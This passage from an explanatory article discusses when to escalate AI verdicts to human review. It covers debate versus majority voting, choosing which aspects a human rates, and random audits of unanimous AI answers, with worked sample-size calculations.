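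| Three opening answers | Questions | Debate corrected a wrong vote | Debate overturned a correct vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate did little harm when all three answers differed, partly because the vote was right on only about 12 of those 74 questions. But 31 of the 47 corrections came on questions where at least two answers matched, and debate also overturned 35 correct votes on those questions. Debating only when all three answers differ is therefore fairly safe, but it would miss most of the corrections.

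Debating only when all three answers differed gave 45.0% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for debating every question. A perfect choice between voting and debate on each question would have given 56.0%. With Ministral 3 8B, the same rule gave 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for voting alone and 58.0% for a perfect choice. Neither gain over the best single procedure is statistically significant.

Hu and colleagues also looked for a way to find unanimous answers that were wrong with little extra computation. They asked Llama to give one reason why its answer might be wrong, then keep or change the answer. Llama changed its answer in all 127 unanimous cases, including the 66 in which it had been right, so the challenge did not help identify which cases needed a debate. The wording of the request may have caused this, and a stronger model might respond more sensibly.

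### What to ask the human

If a case does go to a human, that person doesn't necessarily have to review all of it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied which parts to ask about. In their setting, an AI system rates every aspect of a case, a human rates only a few, and a statistical model combines the ratings into an overall verdict. In the simplest version, the value of asking a human about aspect j is

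$$\beta_j^2\times\operatorname{Var}(H_j^{\perp})$$

Here H_j^⊥ is the part of the human's rating that the AI's ratings can't predict, and β_j measures how strongly that part affects the verdict. The size of the gap between human and AI ratings does not matter in itself. If an AI system rates every paper's rigor two points too high, one can subtract two. But if it gives nearly every paper the same rating for rigor while human ratings vary widely, a human opinion is valuable, provided that rigor affects the verdict.

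Tan and colleagues applied the rule to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference, with ten aspects for each paper. Human ratings on three well-chosen aspects predicted the reviewers' average score almost as well as ratings on all ten, and the average errors differed by at most 0.013. Choosing the aspects on which humans and AI disagreed most worked substantially worse.

However, a language model inferred the human ratings from published reviews, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the results look too good. They also predicted what reviewers thought of a paper, which can differ from whether the paper is correct.

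Still, the principle applies to the proof. The disputed lemma is an obvious place to start, because the theorem depends on it and the systems disagree about it. But if the seven systems approve nearly every limiting argument, sound or not, their approval is weak evidence that the one in this proof is sound. The mathematician should then ask the specialist about that argument too, even though no system objected to it.

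### Auditing unanimous cases

Like arbitration in breast screening, escalation rules based on votes or confidence miss errors that every system makes confidently. In Kota's experiment, the majority vote was wrong on 203 questions, and the models had been unanimous on 114 of them. One question was whether the S&P 500 stock index had passed a certain level by a given date. It had, but the search returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered no because no source reported the event.

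A stronger judge may not help with such errors. Li and colleagues found 2,332 cases in which JEV was completely confident. JEV was wrong on about 50 of them, and JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332. Some of the 50 apparent errors probably come from faulty labels, but sending the cases to GPT-6 would have corrected almost none of the real errors.

One remedy is to have a human check a random sample of the unanimous cases as well. If a share e of these cases is wrong, the probability that n audits include at least one error is

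$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If the error rate is 2%, 35 audits have about an even chance of including an error. The chance rises to 90% with 114 audits and to 95% with 149. If 149 audits find nothing, the user can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%. Finding one error shows that the procedure can fail but gives little information about how often. Estimating a 2% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 audits.

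Whether auditing is practical depends on the kind of work. Kota's strict rule accepted 563 answers, of which 12 (about 2%) were wrong. It left 626 of the 1,189 questions for humans, and 149 audits would raise that number to 775. Proofs take far longer to audit. At two weeks each, 149 audits would take one specialist almost six years. They would show how far to trust unanimous verdicts on similar proofs, but not whether a particular proof is valid.

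These numbers hold only if the auditor recognizes every error. An auditor who notices only 70% of errors needs 213 audits instead of 149. The auditor should judge each case before learning what the systems decided, because a unanimous verdict could easily sway their judgment.

Auditors can save time if they suspect a particular weakness. Suppose a tenth of the accepted proofs rely on a limiting argument, and the systems were wrong to accept a fifth of those but made no other errors. The overall error rate is again 2%. But if the auditors sample only proofs that rely on a limiting argument, 14 audits give them a 95% chance of finding an error.
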